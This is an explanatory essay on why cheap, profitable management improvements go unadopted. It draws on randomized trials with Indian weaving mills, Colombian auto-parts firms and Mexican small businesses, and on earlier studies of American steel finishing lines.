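# Randomized trials of management interventions and the limits of organizational self-improvement

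## Why a cheap improvement left undone is a puzzle

In a randomized trial of a management intervention, researchers choose some organizations at random, offer them a change in how they run their work, such as a daily review of defects, and later compare them with organizations that got no offer. Economists call a repeatable routine for running work, like the defect review, a management practice. These trials have repeatedly found improvements that cost little and paid well but that the organizations had never made themselves. Weaving mills in India left some of these improvements undone until free consultants arrived, and soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, were slow to adopt a cutting die that saved material.

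An unclaimed gain is an improvement that would be worth more than it costs, but that an organization has not made even though it could. Why such gains go unclaimed is a practical question for factories, city governments and, more recently, firms that give work to AI agents (AI models that act over many steps with tools, such as running code). It is also a theoretical puzzle, because a simple argument implies that the gains should hardly exist.

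### The argument from profit

If a change to the way a plant works would bring in more money than it costs, an owner who wants profit will make it. If the owner is too busy or too dull to see it, a rival will make the same change, undercut the owner's prices and take the customers, or a buyer will acquire the plant and run it properly. The argument holds even if some managers are not clever, because the market removes them.

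Competition can take a long time to displace less productive firms. In a comment on *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, a study of American steel plants by Ichniowski and Shaw (1995), the economist Robert Crandall said that minimills (smaller mills that make steel from scrap) were roughly three times as productive as the big integrated companies. He said the minimills had driven the big companies out of virtually every product line they entered. Even with that advantage, this took up to twenty years, so a rival with a five percent advantage would presumably need longer.

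### How far apart similar firms are

If the argument held strictly, firms making the same thing would be about equally good at it. One way to check is to compare their total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs together. Output per worker is a less suitable measure because a plant can raise it just by buying machines. In the usual notation, output is Y = A × F(K, L, M), where K is capital, L is labour, M is materials, and A, the remaining multiplier, is total factor productivity. A plant with a higher A gets more output from the same machines, hours and materials.

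The gaps in A are big. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio exceeds five to one. The gaps also last, with a plant keeping roughly 60 to 80 percent of its lead from one year to the next. Taken at face value, that rate would halve a lead in one to three years, so something does shrink the gaps, though new ones keep appearing.

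Official American figures show a similar gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) covers 86 manufacturing industries and compares the 75th percentile with the 25th, a narrower interval than Syverson's. In the average industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile had about 2.6 times the output per hour of the plant at the 25th. For total factor productivity, the ratio was about 1.7, compared with about 1.6 in 1987, so three decades of competition had not closed the gap.

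It is harder to say how much of this spread is real. Total factor productivity is a residual, and Syverson warns that any input statisticians fail to measure, such as better-quality materials or an unusually skilled crew, gets counted as productivity. Most of the data also record revenue instead of physical output, so a plant that can charge high prices looks efficient. But efficient plants often charge less, so revenue can also understate their productivity. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared what American plants originally reported with the edited census files that researchers commonly use, and found substantially more spread in the original reports. Some of that extra spread must be typing errors, and some may be true differences that the editing removed. Industry categories can also be broad. Beverages, which had one of the widest spreads in the official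 figures, includes everything from bottled water and ice to wine and spirits.

Researchers use management surveys to try to explain part of the productivity gap. They give each plant a practice score from 0 to 1, which is the share of a fixed list of practices that the plant uses. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants with the Census Bureau and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the productivity spread, about as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. More surprisingly, 40 percent of the variation in practices lies between plants of the same firm, so a firm with one well-run plant often has a worse-run one elsewhere. General ignorance of good practices doesn't explain this well, unless knowledge spreads poorly within firms.

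### Thirty-six steel finishing lines

The best way around the bottled-water-and-wine problem is to compare production units that are alike. Ichniowski and Shaw visited 45 American steel finishing lines and got operating data from 36 of them, 2,190 monthly records in all. Each line unrolls a coil of steel, welds its tail to the next coil so that the sheet never stops, treats the sheet and rolls it up again. Most have seven or eight operators. Ichniowski and Shaw measured performance by uptime, the share of scheduled hours in which the line runs.

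Lines with traditional practices (narrow jobs, close supervision, few or no teams) ran about 88 percent of the time, while lines with the full set of newer practices (including problem-solving teams, job rotation, careful hiring, incentive pay, training and a promise of job security) ran about 94.2 percent. Ichniowski and Shaw used one line's cost records to value the difference at $172,980 a month, or more than $20 million over ten years. Yet only 11 percent of the lines had the full set in 1992.

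Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, used the same lines to show that those with a set of the new practices were substantially more productive, while single practices adopted alone had no effect. Economists call practices complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Teams and job security are complementary because operators know things about the line that managers do not, but an operator who suspects that a labour-saving idea will eliminate a friend's job keeps quiet, so a team without job security produces few ideas. A firm can therefore miss a gain in good faith if it tries teams alone, sees no effect, and concludes that the whole package is a fad.

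The data cannot quite establish that the old mills could have gained $172,980 a month by adopting the full set of practices. No line made that switch while Ichniowski and Shaw were observing, so the figure comes only from comparing different lines. The lines with the full set were either newly built or had reopened under new owners, so they had new relationships, often new workers, and perhaps other advantages that nobody recorded. The evidence for smaller steps is better. When old lines adopted more of the practices, but not all, their uptime rose by about as much as the comparison between lines would predict, with the same equipment and workers.

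That still doesn't explain why those lines changed when they did. Ichniowski and Shaw looked for other simultaneous changes on their visits and found none that would explain the improvement. But they also say that threats of closure and new managers can prompt an old line to change, and either might make a line run better whatever happened to job rotation. I would not be surprised if the practices caused most of the improvement, but the records cannot separate their effects from those of the other changes.

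Plants choose their practices for reasons. Those that adopt a practice are probably the ones with most to gain from it, so their results may be a poor guide to what a plant that held back would get. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw faced this problem in *Using "Insider Econometrics" to Study Productivity*, where they studied American valve makers that had bought new computer-controlled machines. They wrote that the return to random adoption is difficult to estimate with any data that do not come from an experiment.

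### What random assignment adds

In an experiment, chance decides which plants get the intervention (the treatment group) and which do not (the control group). Plants with good managers, loyal workers or a full order book are as likely to land in one group as in the other, and with enough plants the differences between the groups roughly cancel. Rothstein and von Wachter (2016), in *Social Experiments in the Labor Market*, describe random assignment as a powerful solution to the selection problems of other research.

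Researchers can randomize an offer, but they cannot make a plant manager accept it. Suppose they offer training to 50 of 100 plants, and 30 accept. Comparing those 30 with the control group would bring back the problem of self-selection, because the keen plants are the ones that accepted. The safe comparison is between all 50 plants offered training and the 50 not offered it. The average difference between everyone offered an intervention and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it, is called the intention-to-treat effect. If training raises output by 10 percent in the 30 plants that accept and does nothing in the other 20, the intention-to-treat effect is 6 percent.

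A trial measures the effect only on the plants that agreed to take part, and the researchers usually pay for the help, which removes one of the costs that might have kept a plant from acting. A positive result therefore shows that the change worked, but not why nobody had made it earlier.

### Five explanations

There are five main candidates. They overlap in practice, but each implies something that a trial or a good set of records could check.

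| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost: the change costs more than outsiders can see | Total profit does not rise, and firms drop the change when free help ends | Firms keep the change at their own expense and total profit rises |
| Not noticed or not believed: managers do not know of the gain or doubt it | Information or a demonstration is enough to bring adoption | Managers already knew and believed the figures, and still did nothing |
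| Conflict of interest inside the organization: people whose help it needs would lose | Adoption rises when the firm compensates them | Compensation changes nothing, or nobody stood to lose |
| Failure to carry out or keep up: managers want the change but never start it or let it lapse | A practice that everyone agrees is paying lapses, and performance falls back | The practice continues for years without outside prompting |
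| Weak competition: the firm survives without the change | Adoption rises after a strong rival enters the market | Firms under heavy pressure leave the same gain unclaimed |

The steel mills provide a little evidence on all of these. Ignorance does not seem to be a sufficient explanation, since every newly built line opened with most or all of the newer practices, and people running the old lines could see this. Still, researchers who had surveyed firms in many countries reported in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay that a surprisingly large number of managers could not judge objectively how badly their own firms were run.

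Ichniowski and Shaw found conflict of interest throughout their interviews. Foremen wondered whether employee participation was a way to abolish foremen. At one mill, workers joked that LMPT, short for Labor-Management Participation Teams, stood for "Less Manhours Per Ton". The interviews also showed failure to carry out changes. New managers who favoured the practices often felt unable to push them past the workforce and front-line supervisors.

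The evidence on competition is mixed. Production lines that faced more new competitors tended to have more of the newer practices, but old lines whose competitors multiplied during the study changed less. Ichniowski and Shaw suggest that the extra rivals shortened the time in which an investment could pay off. Weak competition is also an incomplete explanation, because it accounts for how a wasteful firm survives but not for why its owner would forgo the extra profit.

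Fear of closure led some mills to change. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Encouraging Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity*, an account of Shaw's research on minimills, reports that only 12 percent of the lines had teams at the start of the study. Shaw explained what finally brought change in some companies: "What it's taken is for companies to bottom out." Such a crisis fits several explanations. It can spur a complacent manager to act, and it can also lead workers to concede, which makes change easier.

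### When leaving it undone is correct

Defenders of the hidden-cost view can say that managers know their own plants better than researchers do. A researcher sees an average return across many plants, while a manager knows how long one plant is likely to stay open, how its workforce will react and what else needs doing this month. If the return varies from plant to plant, the plants that have not adopted the improvement are disproportionately those where it would be unprofitable, and what looks like neglect is a correct judgement.

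The steel mills fit this reading surprisingly well. The $172,980 a month is net of the practices' direct costs, but not of the cost of getting an old workforce to accept them. A line with two years left to run could yield only about $4 million of the promised $20 million. Crandall also surmised, without line-by-line figures, that companies kept surplus plants running inefficiently because closing one could bankrupt them. Union contracts from the late 1970s and early 1980s entitled many long-serving workers to early retirement benefits if their plant closed, worth perhaps $100,000 to $200,000 each. With surplus plants kept open, extra output from one line would only have forced cuts elsewhere. If Crandall is right, a manager who ignored the uptime gain had a better grasp of its value than the productivity regressions could provide.

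Management time is the most common hidden cost. Suppose a plant is considering a daily defect review that would cost $40,000 to set up and save $60,000 of scrap a year, paying for itself in eight months. The review would also take six hours a week of the plant manager's time, or 300 hours over a 50-week year. At the manager's wage of $60 an hour, that time costs $18,000. The yearly gain falls to $42,000 and the payback period rises to a little over eleven months, which is still excellent.

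But suppose the manager would otherwise have spent those hours with customers, winning orders that bring in $220 of profit an hour. The review then costs $66,000 a year in lost orders to save $60,000 in scrap, so the plant loses $6,000 every year and never recovers the $40,000 set-up cost. Even ignoring that cost, the review saves money only if an hour of the manager's time is worth less than $200, and the accounts don't record what that hour is worth. Researchers who counted only defects would judge the review a success, but they would detect the lost orders if they tracked the whole plant's profit for long enough.

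But if an hour of management earns $220 and costs $60, the owner should hire a second manager. By not hiring one, the owner forgoes a larger gain than the one the hidden-cost view was meant to explain away. Defenders of that view then have to explain why capable managers are so scarce, or why the owner will not trust one with the plant.

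## Indian weaving mills given free consultants

In 2008 five economists offered free management consulting to cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai and randomly chose which would get the full course. Productivity in the mills that got it rose by 17 percent in the first year, as Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The firms had been running for 20 years on average and employed about 270 people each, which put them in the top 1 percent of Indian manufacturers by size. Families owned and ran all of them.

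Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) described the recruitment in an earlier version of the paper, also called *Does Management Matter?*. A large international consulting firm telephoned 66 weaving firms with the offer. Thirty-four were interested, and 17 agreed to commit about a day a week of their senior managers' time. Those 17 firms had 28 plants. The researchers could afford to collect detailed performance data from only 20, which they called the experimental plants. They randomly assigned 14 of these, belonging to 11 firms, to the treatment group and the other 6, belonging to 6 firms, to the control group. They tracked management practices in the remaining 8 plants but gave them no direct help.

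The consultants chose 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices included servicing looms before they break, labelling yarn by type and colour, meeting every day to discuss defects, and rewarding managers for performance. The plants' practice scores are based on these 38.

All 20 experimental plants got a one-month diagnosis, which ended with a detailed analysis and recommendations. The treated plants then got four more months of help carrying them out. For example, a consultant would sit in on the new daily meetings for the first few weeks and show the managers how to run them. Up to August 2010, treated plants received an average of 733 hours of consulting and control plants 225. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding this help to advice, and probably understates the effect of consulting compared with none at all.

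### From recording defects to acting on them

Before the consultants came, 93 percent of the treated plants recorded quality defects. Only 29 percent looked at the records daily or sorted them by type of defect, and none had a standard way to analyse and act on them. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19 percent of the workforce only checked and mended cloth, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials. The mills also held about four months' worth of yarn, including some they did not know they had. The best-run plant used 55 percent of the 38 practices, and the worst used 8 percent.

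The daily defect review shows how the new practices worked. Before, when a loom developed a fault, menders repaired the bad cloth but had no means of getting the loom fixed and no reason to try, so the fault could go on for weeks. Now staff combined each day's defects into a single index, weighted by severity, and managers discussed it the next morning, so a faulty loom showed up within a day. Over time, the records also showed which designs, yarns and weavers produced the most defects, so a mill could drop a troublesome design from its catalogue.

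The treated plants' average practice score rose from 0.25 to 0.60 by 2011, while the control plants' rose from 0.28 to 0.40. The average score of more than a hundred other plants around Mumbai did not change over the same years. The treated plants adopted the practices gradually because many directors were sceptical. The consultants usually began with something easy in one part of the factory, such as preventive maintenance on a few trial looms, and extended it once the directors had seen it work.

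Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support, puts the fall in defects at about a third, while J-PAL puts it at roughly half. Both figures can be derived from the 2011 estimates. Defects fell by an average of 32 percent over all the weeks after the help began, including early weeks when little had changed. The estimates imply a fall of a little over half for a plant that had changed its practices as much as the average treated plant eventually did. Yarn stocks fell by about a sixth, as staff catalogued old yarn, sold some and sent samples of the rest to the designers so they could use it up.

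Output rose by 9.4 percent and total factor productivity by 16.6 percent. Productivity rose more than output because the mills also held less yarn in stock and used less labour for mending. In the 2011 paper's calculation, yarn made up 8 percent of a mill's capital, so a 16.4 percent cut in yarn reduced capital by 1.3 percent. Capital had a weight of 0.42 in production, so this reduction alone raised productivity by about 0.6 percent.

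The estimated gain in profit was about $325,000 per treated plant per year. The researchers calculated this by putting a price on each operating improvement, for instance by converting fewer hours of mending into a lower wage bill. They had to do this because the owners would not show their profit-and-loss accounts, and told the researchers that they under-reported profits to avoid tax. The figure is plausible, but it depends on those conversions.

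### What the consulting would have cost

The project paid about $75,000 per treated plant and $20,000 per control plant, half the commercial rate. The consulting firm also provided its partners' time for free. The consultants estimated that a mill would have paid about $250,000 for the same service on the open market. Purchases such as new display boards, yarn racks, rewards and second-hand computers added less than $3,000 per firm.

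| Price of the consulting | Yearly gain in profit | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| $75,000 (project's price) | $325,000 | just under 3 months |
| $250,000 (market price) | $325,000 | about 9 months |

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, a draft of their follow-up study, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) call this a 130 percent one-year return on the market price. That is the yearly gain divided by the market price, so an owner who paid that price would be about $75,000 ahead after one year.

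These figures leave out the directors' own time, which was one of the main reasons firms gave for refusing the free offer. If a director had to keep spending a day a week on the new practices, or 50 days a year, each day would have to be worth more than $6,500 in some other use to cancel the gain. Owners occasionally mentioned profits of $500,000 to $1 million a year, and even $1 million is about $3,300 per working day for the whole firm. The owners had reason to understate their profits, and some had property or retail businesses that may have paid better than weaving, but it still seems unlikely that one director's day was worth $6,500.

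Some evidence suggests that the practices also saved owners time. Daily figures on stock, quality and output made theft and neglect easier to spot, so owners could leave more decisions to plant managers. An increase in practices as large as the one at the treated plants was typically associated with an owner visiting the factory three times a week instead of every day.

### Seventeen firms, all volunteers

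The trial's obvious weakness is its small size. The researchers had about 100 weeks of data from each plant, which evens out disruptions such as broken looms and sick weavers, but they studied only 17 firms, so one or two lucky firms could produce an apparent effect.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the results could be due to chance. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 treatment firms out of 17. They calculated the effect each choice would have given and compared it with the actual effect. For defects, fewer than 2 percent of the choices gave an effect as large as the actual one. For yarn stocks, the test could not rule out chance. The results for individual plants are reassuring, since quality and output improved in every treated plant, while the changes in control plants were scattered around zero.

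The firms had also volunteered. The 17 that took part resembled the 49 that did not in assets and general management quality, but they may have differed in how willing their owners were to listen. We cannot tell from the trial what the consultants would have achieved in mills whose owners turned them down.

The consultants scored the management practices and collected the performance data themselves, so they were in effect grading their own work. A member of the research team visited about every other month, reviewed the numbers with the directors and looked at the factory floor. I would put more weight on the output figures than on the exact practice scores, because output came from machine logs, which leave less room for generous scoring than a judgement about whether the floor is tidy. The control plants also had consultants present, though for under a third as many hours, so the presence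 of observers alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Why the owners had not done it already

Every two months the consultants recorded why each plant was not using each missing practice. They used a flow chart to check whether something outside the firm, such as labour law, prevented the practice, whether the plant had heard of it, whether the existing staff and equipment could do it, and whether the owner thought it would be profitable.

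At the start, plants had never heard of about 15 percent of the practices, mostly the more modern ones such as regular review meetings and posted operating procedures. For slightly over 45 percent, the obstacle was a wrong belief about whether the practice would be profitable. Many owners said they had no need to control quality because theirs was as good as that of other local mills. The comparison was often accurate, but the other mills also had poor quality. Owners also knew about preventive maintenance but preferred to run a loom until it broke.

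Firms could afford the practices themselves. The median firm invested $140,000 over the two years of the project, so it could have found a few thousand dollars for racks and display boards. Time was a more serious problem. Owners already worked 68 hours a week on average, and some put off a practice for months even after accepting that it would be profitable.

The researchers concluded that information was the main barrier, but their classification somewhat favored this conclusion. If an owner thought a practice would be unprofitable and the consultant disagreed, the consultant recorded the owner as having incorrect information. Later results showed that the consultants were right about quality control, but nobody tested all 38 practices separately.

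The control plants offer a better test of whether owners lacked only information, because they too received a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. Their score rose by 12 points, against 35 for the treated plants, so diagnosis and advice alone produced about a third of the gain that came with four more months of help. In those months, consultants demonstrated the practices on the owners' own looms, which could change their minds, and also set up the meetings and kept them going. The treated plants received both together, so the trial cannot show whether the control plants improved less because their owners doubted the advice or because they failed to carry it out.

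Conflicts of interest may also have contributed. Daily stock records make it harder for a plant manager to steal yarn, and the consultants reported that the plants with the least cooperative managers tended to change least. But the trial did not test whether paying such managers to cooperate would have helped.

To explain how such firms survived, a policy brief with the same title as the main paper (Bloom 2011) pointed to restrictions on foreign ownership and a 50 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Well-run Indian rivals were not much of a threat either. Overloaded courts gave owners little protection against dishonest managers, so owners kept important decisions within the family. As a result, the number of a director's brothers and sons predicted a firm's size much better than its management did (a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.22). The best-managed firm in the trial had only one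 production plant, largely because its owner had no brother or son to run another.

The economist Chris Blattman drew a different lesson from the family problem in *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks*. He argued that the crucial change was the data, which let families watch their employees closely enough to trust them with more decisions. In that case, many owners lacked a way to check on people outside the family more than they lacked a list of good practices. This fits with both the extra authority that plant managers received and the treated firms opening more plants than the control firms within three years. But many of the 38 practices consist of collecting or reviewing data, so the trial cannot show how much the data mattered on their own.

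### The return visit in 2017

Two of the researchers had once worked at a consulting firm whose rule of thumb was that improvements like these last about three years. In January 2017 the researchers went back with the same consulting partners and project manager. All 17 firms agreed to take part, although one was closing because its owner had died. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better managed than the control plants.

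| Average practice score | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated plants | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Control plants | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The treated plants' score had lost 40 percent of its rise. This loss is smaller than "about half" because the plants also adopted a few new practices in the meantime. The control plants had lost about two thirds of their smaller rise. They may have lost a larger share because the practices are complementary, which makes a partial set less worth keeping. With six control plants, the difference could also be noise.

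Before the visit, the four researchers and three people from the consulting firm Accenture had each predicted the scores. On average they expected 0.40 in the treated plants and 0.29 in the control plants, and both averages were too low.

The treated plants clearly kept an advantage, but it may well have narrowed. In the table, the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points in 2011 to 14 in 2017. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for each plant's starting score, puts the gap at 20.6 points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017, and they concluded that the effect had not changed. But adjusting for starting scores should move the gap by about the same amount in both years, so it does not explain why the gap shrinks in the table and hardly changes in the model. Plant closures and missing scores may account for some of the discrepancy.

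Meanwhile, directors of the treated firms had copied the practices to their other plants at their own expense. Without direct help, those plants reached a score of 0.47, level with the plants where the consultants had worked. Practices hardly spread between firms in the study. The American Economic Association's *Keeping up best practices* (2020) notes that plants in the control firms did not learn from the treated ones. When control plants did copy from anyone, it was usually from mills outside the study. A mill could therefore run much better than its neighbours for years without being copied, which helps explain how the gain could have gone unclaimed for so long.

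### What stuck and what lapsed

An earlier draft of the follow-up (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) breaks the scores down by practice. The shares below cover all plants in the treatment firms, including those where consultants had not worked.

| Practice | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record defects by type | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| Carry out preventive maintenance | 40% | 70% | 95% |
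| Meet daily with the production team about efficiency | 5% | 70% | 80% |
| Monitor defects daily | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Analyse defects and make an action plan | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Display standard procedures for quality staff | 5% | 60% | 0% |

Plants kept the practices that kept the looms running. Written procedures disappeared completely from the walls, though this may not have mattered much. By 2017 nearly every plant sorted its defects by type, but only half looked at the records every day and fewer than a third had a plan for acting on them. This was still better than in 2008, but the mills had partly returned to their old habit of recording defects and doing little about them.

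The researchers asked directors and plant managers why each practice had lapsed. In the treated plants, a new plant manager accounted for 59 percent of the lapses, a shortage of directors' time for 23 percent, and a belief that the practice did no good for 17 percent. In the control plants, that belief accounted for half of the lapses. Seeing a practice work may have made managers less likely to doubt it later, without making it more likely to survive the departure of the person who ran it.

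These explanations were given years later, and it is easy to blame a manager who has left. The researchers could not trace the departed managers to get their accounts. Manager departures were also not randomized. But new managers were not noticeably more common in the treated plants or in those with high scores in 2011, and practices declined more in treated plants that had changed managers than in those that had not. There is fairly good evidence that some of the gain was lost when managers left. In those plants, the practices had depended on one manager, and the firm had no reliable way to pass them on.

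### Did any mill go on improving by itself?

According to one theory of good management, often associated with Toyota, a firm that starts measuring its work will keep finding more to improve. Each practice also makes the next one easier to adopt. For example, a mill cannot set sensible targets for its yarn stock until it records the yarn coming in and going out. If the theory applied here, the treated plants should have kept improving after the consultants left.

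Every treated plant improved between 2008 and 2011, and every one still open had slipped back by 2017. So there were no mills behind the averages that had learned to improve themselves.

By 2017 the treated firms had also adopted more marketing practices than the control firms, though the programme's 38 practices did not include marketing. They had also hired more consultants with their own money, mostly local specialists who gave practical advice on looms, fabrics or selling. Both results are suggestive at best under the permutation tests, but they are consistent with a change in what the owners thought was worth paying for.

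Productivity also seems to have kept rising, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The follow-up study reports that output per worker was 35 percent higher in treated firms than in control firms by 2017, but the researchers estimated this figure from looms per employee rather than measuring output per worker that year. They found that treated firms had 51 percent more looms per employee than they would have had without the programme. In a 2011 survey of local textile firms, a 1 percent rise in looms per employee was associated with a 0.734 percent rise in output per employee. Applying that relation to the 51 percent increase gives the 35 percent figure.

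The imputed figure is close to the gain found after ten years among Italian firms that received management training under the Marshall Plan. It assumes that the 2011 relation still held six years later, in firms that had since reorganized. A mill that bought looms needing less attention could also run more of them per worker without being better managed. The follow-up did not measure total factor productivity or profit, so the 17 percent and $325,000 figures apply only to the period of the original trial.

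The researchers suggest that if productivity did rise while the practices were lapsing, workers and managers may have kept learning from experience. Alternatively, the mills may have dropped practices that weren't helping.

### Did the practices suit the mills?

The second possibility is that consultants bring routines designed for richer countries, an old objection to them. Where wages are low, mending bad cloth is cheap, and an elaborate quality system may not be worth the trouble. If so, the owners were right in 2008, and the treated plants should have drifted back to the control plants' level once the help stopped.

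The objection is probably correct for some of the practices. No plant in the treatment firms used a scientific method to set its yarn stocks in 2008, 2011 or 2017, despite months of encouragement. The share of plants that planned their looms in advance rose from 35 to 55 percent, then fell to 10 percent. A practice score of 1 was never the right target for these mills, and some of the fall in scores after 2011 may have come from mills sensibly dropping practices they didn't need.

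The objection does not hold for the whole package. Years after the free help ended, 14 of the 38 practices were still in use at every plant that had adopted them. Directors also paid to introduce many of the practices at plants where no consultant was asking for them. If the practices had cost more than they brought in, the directors could have noticed and would have had no reason to spread them.

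## Auto-parts makers in Colombia and the search for cheaper consulting

The consulting that the Indian mills got for free had a market price of $250,000, more than a tenth of the average Colombian auto-parts maker's yearly sales. Few small firms would pay that much, and few governments could pay it for them. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020) worked with the Colombian government to test two cheaper versions. Local consultants worked with each firm separately in one version and with several firms at once in the other, much as agricultural advisers teach farmers in groups.

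The 159 firms made products such as fenders, tyres, paint and rubber parts, and had 59 employees on average. The researchers sorted them into sets of three firms similar in size, location, productivity and management. Within each set, they randomly assigned one firm to individual consulting, one to group consulting and one to a control group that received neither, which made three groups of 53. As in India, every firm, including the control firms, first received a diagnosis and a plan for improvement.

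Each firm with individual consulting got 500 hours from specialists in logistics, personnel, finance, marketing and production. Each specialist trained the manager responsible for that area and then usually came for four hours a week to help carry out the plan. Firms in the group version sent their managers for these areas to a conference room, where they met managers from two to seven other nearby firms that were not direct competitors. Each group shared 408 hours of consulting. The consultants visited each plant only once a month, so they asked managers to bring photographs of their changes.

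| Result | Individual consulting | Group consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per firm | $28,950 | $10,500 |
| Firms that finished the course | 46 of 53 | 36 of 53 |
| Practice score one year later, out of 100 | +10 points | +9 points |
| Sales over the next three to four years | +5 to 13% (could be chance) | +28 to 33% |
| Employees, in the manufacturing survey | +7 (could be chance) | +13 to 15 |
| Output per worker | +4 to 10% (could be chance) | +11 to 14% (could be chance) |

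These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the firms that dropped out. Both versions improved practices by roughly a third as much as the Indian consulting had. The organization that supplied the consultants also scored the practices. Nobody scored the control firms in 2016, so the researchers compared the group firms' 2016 scores with control scores from 2015. Control scores had been rising slowly, so this comparison makes the group version look slightly better than it was. The sales figures don't have this problem because they came from a compulsory government survey, but that survey covered only 120 of the 159 firms.

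The group firms' yearly profits rose by an estimated $273,000, with a plausible range of $17,400 to $528,000. The added profit would cover the cost of the course in two weeks at the estimated gain, or in about seven months at the bottom of the range.

The Colombian firms gained by selling more, whereas the Indian mills had gained by cutting defects and yarn stocks. Neither defects nor stocks changed measurably in Colombia, where the typical control firm had a defect rate of only 0.7 percent. The peso had lost more than a third of its value against the dollar, which made imported parts more expensive, and the researchers think the extra sales mostly replaced imports.

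The group meetings began only in September 2015 because the government paid late, yet the group firms' sales for all of 2015 were already about 28 percent higher than expected from the control firms' record. Four months of meetings could hardly have produced that difference. Some of it was probably due to chance in the random assignment, and the true effect on sales may be much smaller than the estimate in the table.

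### The same firms ten years on

Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026), in *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, traced the firms through government records up to 2024. By then, 88 percent of the group firms still reported employees, compared with 75 percent of the control firms and about 68 percent of the firms that received individual consulting. No group firm had closed since 2018. Among the firms that were worst managed at the start, 92 percent of the group firms survived, compared with 56 percent of the control firms. The samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the overall one between group and control firms (88 versus 75 percent) about 7 times in 100.

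In 2021 and 2022, group firms sold 55 percent more than control firms and earned 48 percent more profit, or about $475,000 a year. These estimates count closed firms as having no sales or profit, although Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* describes the gains as being among surviving firms. Another set of estimates excludes closed firms and gives each survivor's percentage change equal weight. By that measure, sales were 28 percent higher, about the same lead as in 2015, and profits were only 2 percent higher. Either difference could be due to chance. A few large firms may therefore account for much of the extra profit.

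Other records make it less likely that the results were all due to luck. In government surveys from 2018 and 2020, which the consultants had no part in, control firms used 36 percent of a list of management practices, and the surviving group firms used 6 percentage points more. The difference for individual consulting was less than 1 point. The group firms also became more likely to export than the control firms, and this gap grew over the years, as one would expect if new practices took time to have an effect.

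Interviewers visited nine of the treated firms in 2025. Managers said that practices lasted when they were built into the firm's own systems, such as regular performance indicators, and that some lapsed when staff left, as in India. A maker of rubber parts said the consulting had helped it move from generic parts, which Chinese mass producers sold for less, to parts for particular car models. It then sold these parts in Ecuador and Central America, where people drive similar cars. The researchers had picked firms that had grown and were exporting, so the interviews illustrate how the consulting could help but can't be used to estimate how often it did.

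### Why the cheaper version may have done better

Before the results came in, 15 Colombian policymakers predicted the opposite. On average, they expected individual consulting to raise productivity by 16 percent and group consulting by 7 percent.

The two versions may have worked equally well. For most outcomes the difference between them could be due to chance, and the plausible range for the effect of individual consulting on sales ran from a 7 percent loss to a 38 percent gain. The group firms also got their help a year later, when the weak peso had made it easier to compete with imports, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the peso from the effect of the meetings.

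But there are reasons to think that being in a group helped. The firms had been isolated from one another. In a survey before the consulting, 138 of them each had the option of naming any of the other 158 as a business contact. They named 15 of the 21,804 possible links. A year after the meetings, 54 percent of the group firms were still in occasional contact with others from their group. Later, four of them jointly contested an anti-dumping measure on a raw material they all used.

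Meeting other firms also lets managers compare their own firm with similar ones. In an international management survey, Colombian managers rated their own firms at 3.76 on average, while the surveyors rated them at 2.50. American managers rated theirs at 3.57, and the surveyors gave them 3.32. Managers who believe their firms are already well run have little reason to pay for help. A consultant who disagrees with them has a financial interest in doing so, which a manager from a similar plant nearby doesn't have.

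Iacovone and colleagues found no sign that weaker firms simply copied the best firm in their group. Firms did tend to improve the same practices as the others in their group, but a firm did no better on a practice when another member already had it working well. This would fit with managers trying something new at the same time and comparing notes on what goes wrong. But the link between group members' improvements was weak, and the groups were not formed at random.

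### Small firms in Mexico, tailors in Ghana, managers in China

The evidence from Colombia alone is not enough to establish whether the Indian result repeats. Iacovone and colleagues mention in a footnote that a different consulting programme there, meant to raise exports and productivity, had no effect or a negative one.

Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 firms in the Mexican state of Puebla, with 14 employees on average. They randomly offered 150 of the firms a local consultant for four hours a week over a year. The consulting would normally have cost $11,856, of which the firms paid 10 to 30 percent. From 2010 to 2014, the firms offered a consultant had 57 percent more employees than the control firms and a 72 percent larger wage bill.

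That is a surprisingly large effect, because only 80 of the 150 firms accepted. If the other 70 gained nothing, the participants must have roughly doubled their workforce. A firm with three workers can do that by hiring three more. But the social security agency released only group averages, covering 253 firms, so the researchers could not check whether one or two fast-growing firms had pulled the average up. The surveyed practices changed modestly, with clear increases only in marketing efforts and formal accounts. A rise in profits after one year depended on how the researchers treated extreme values.

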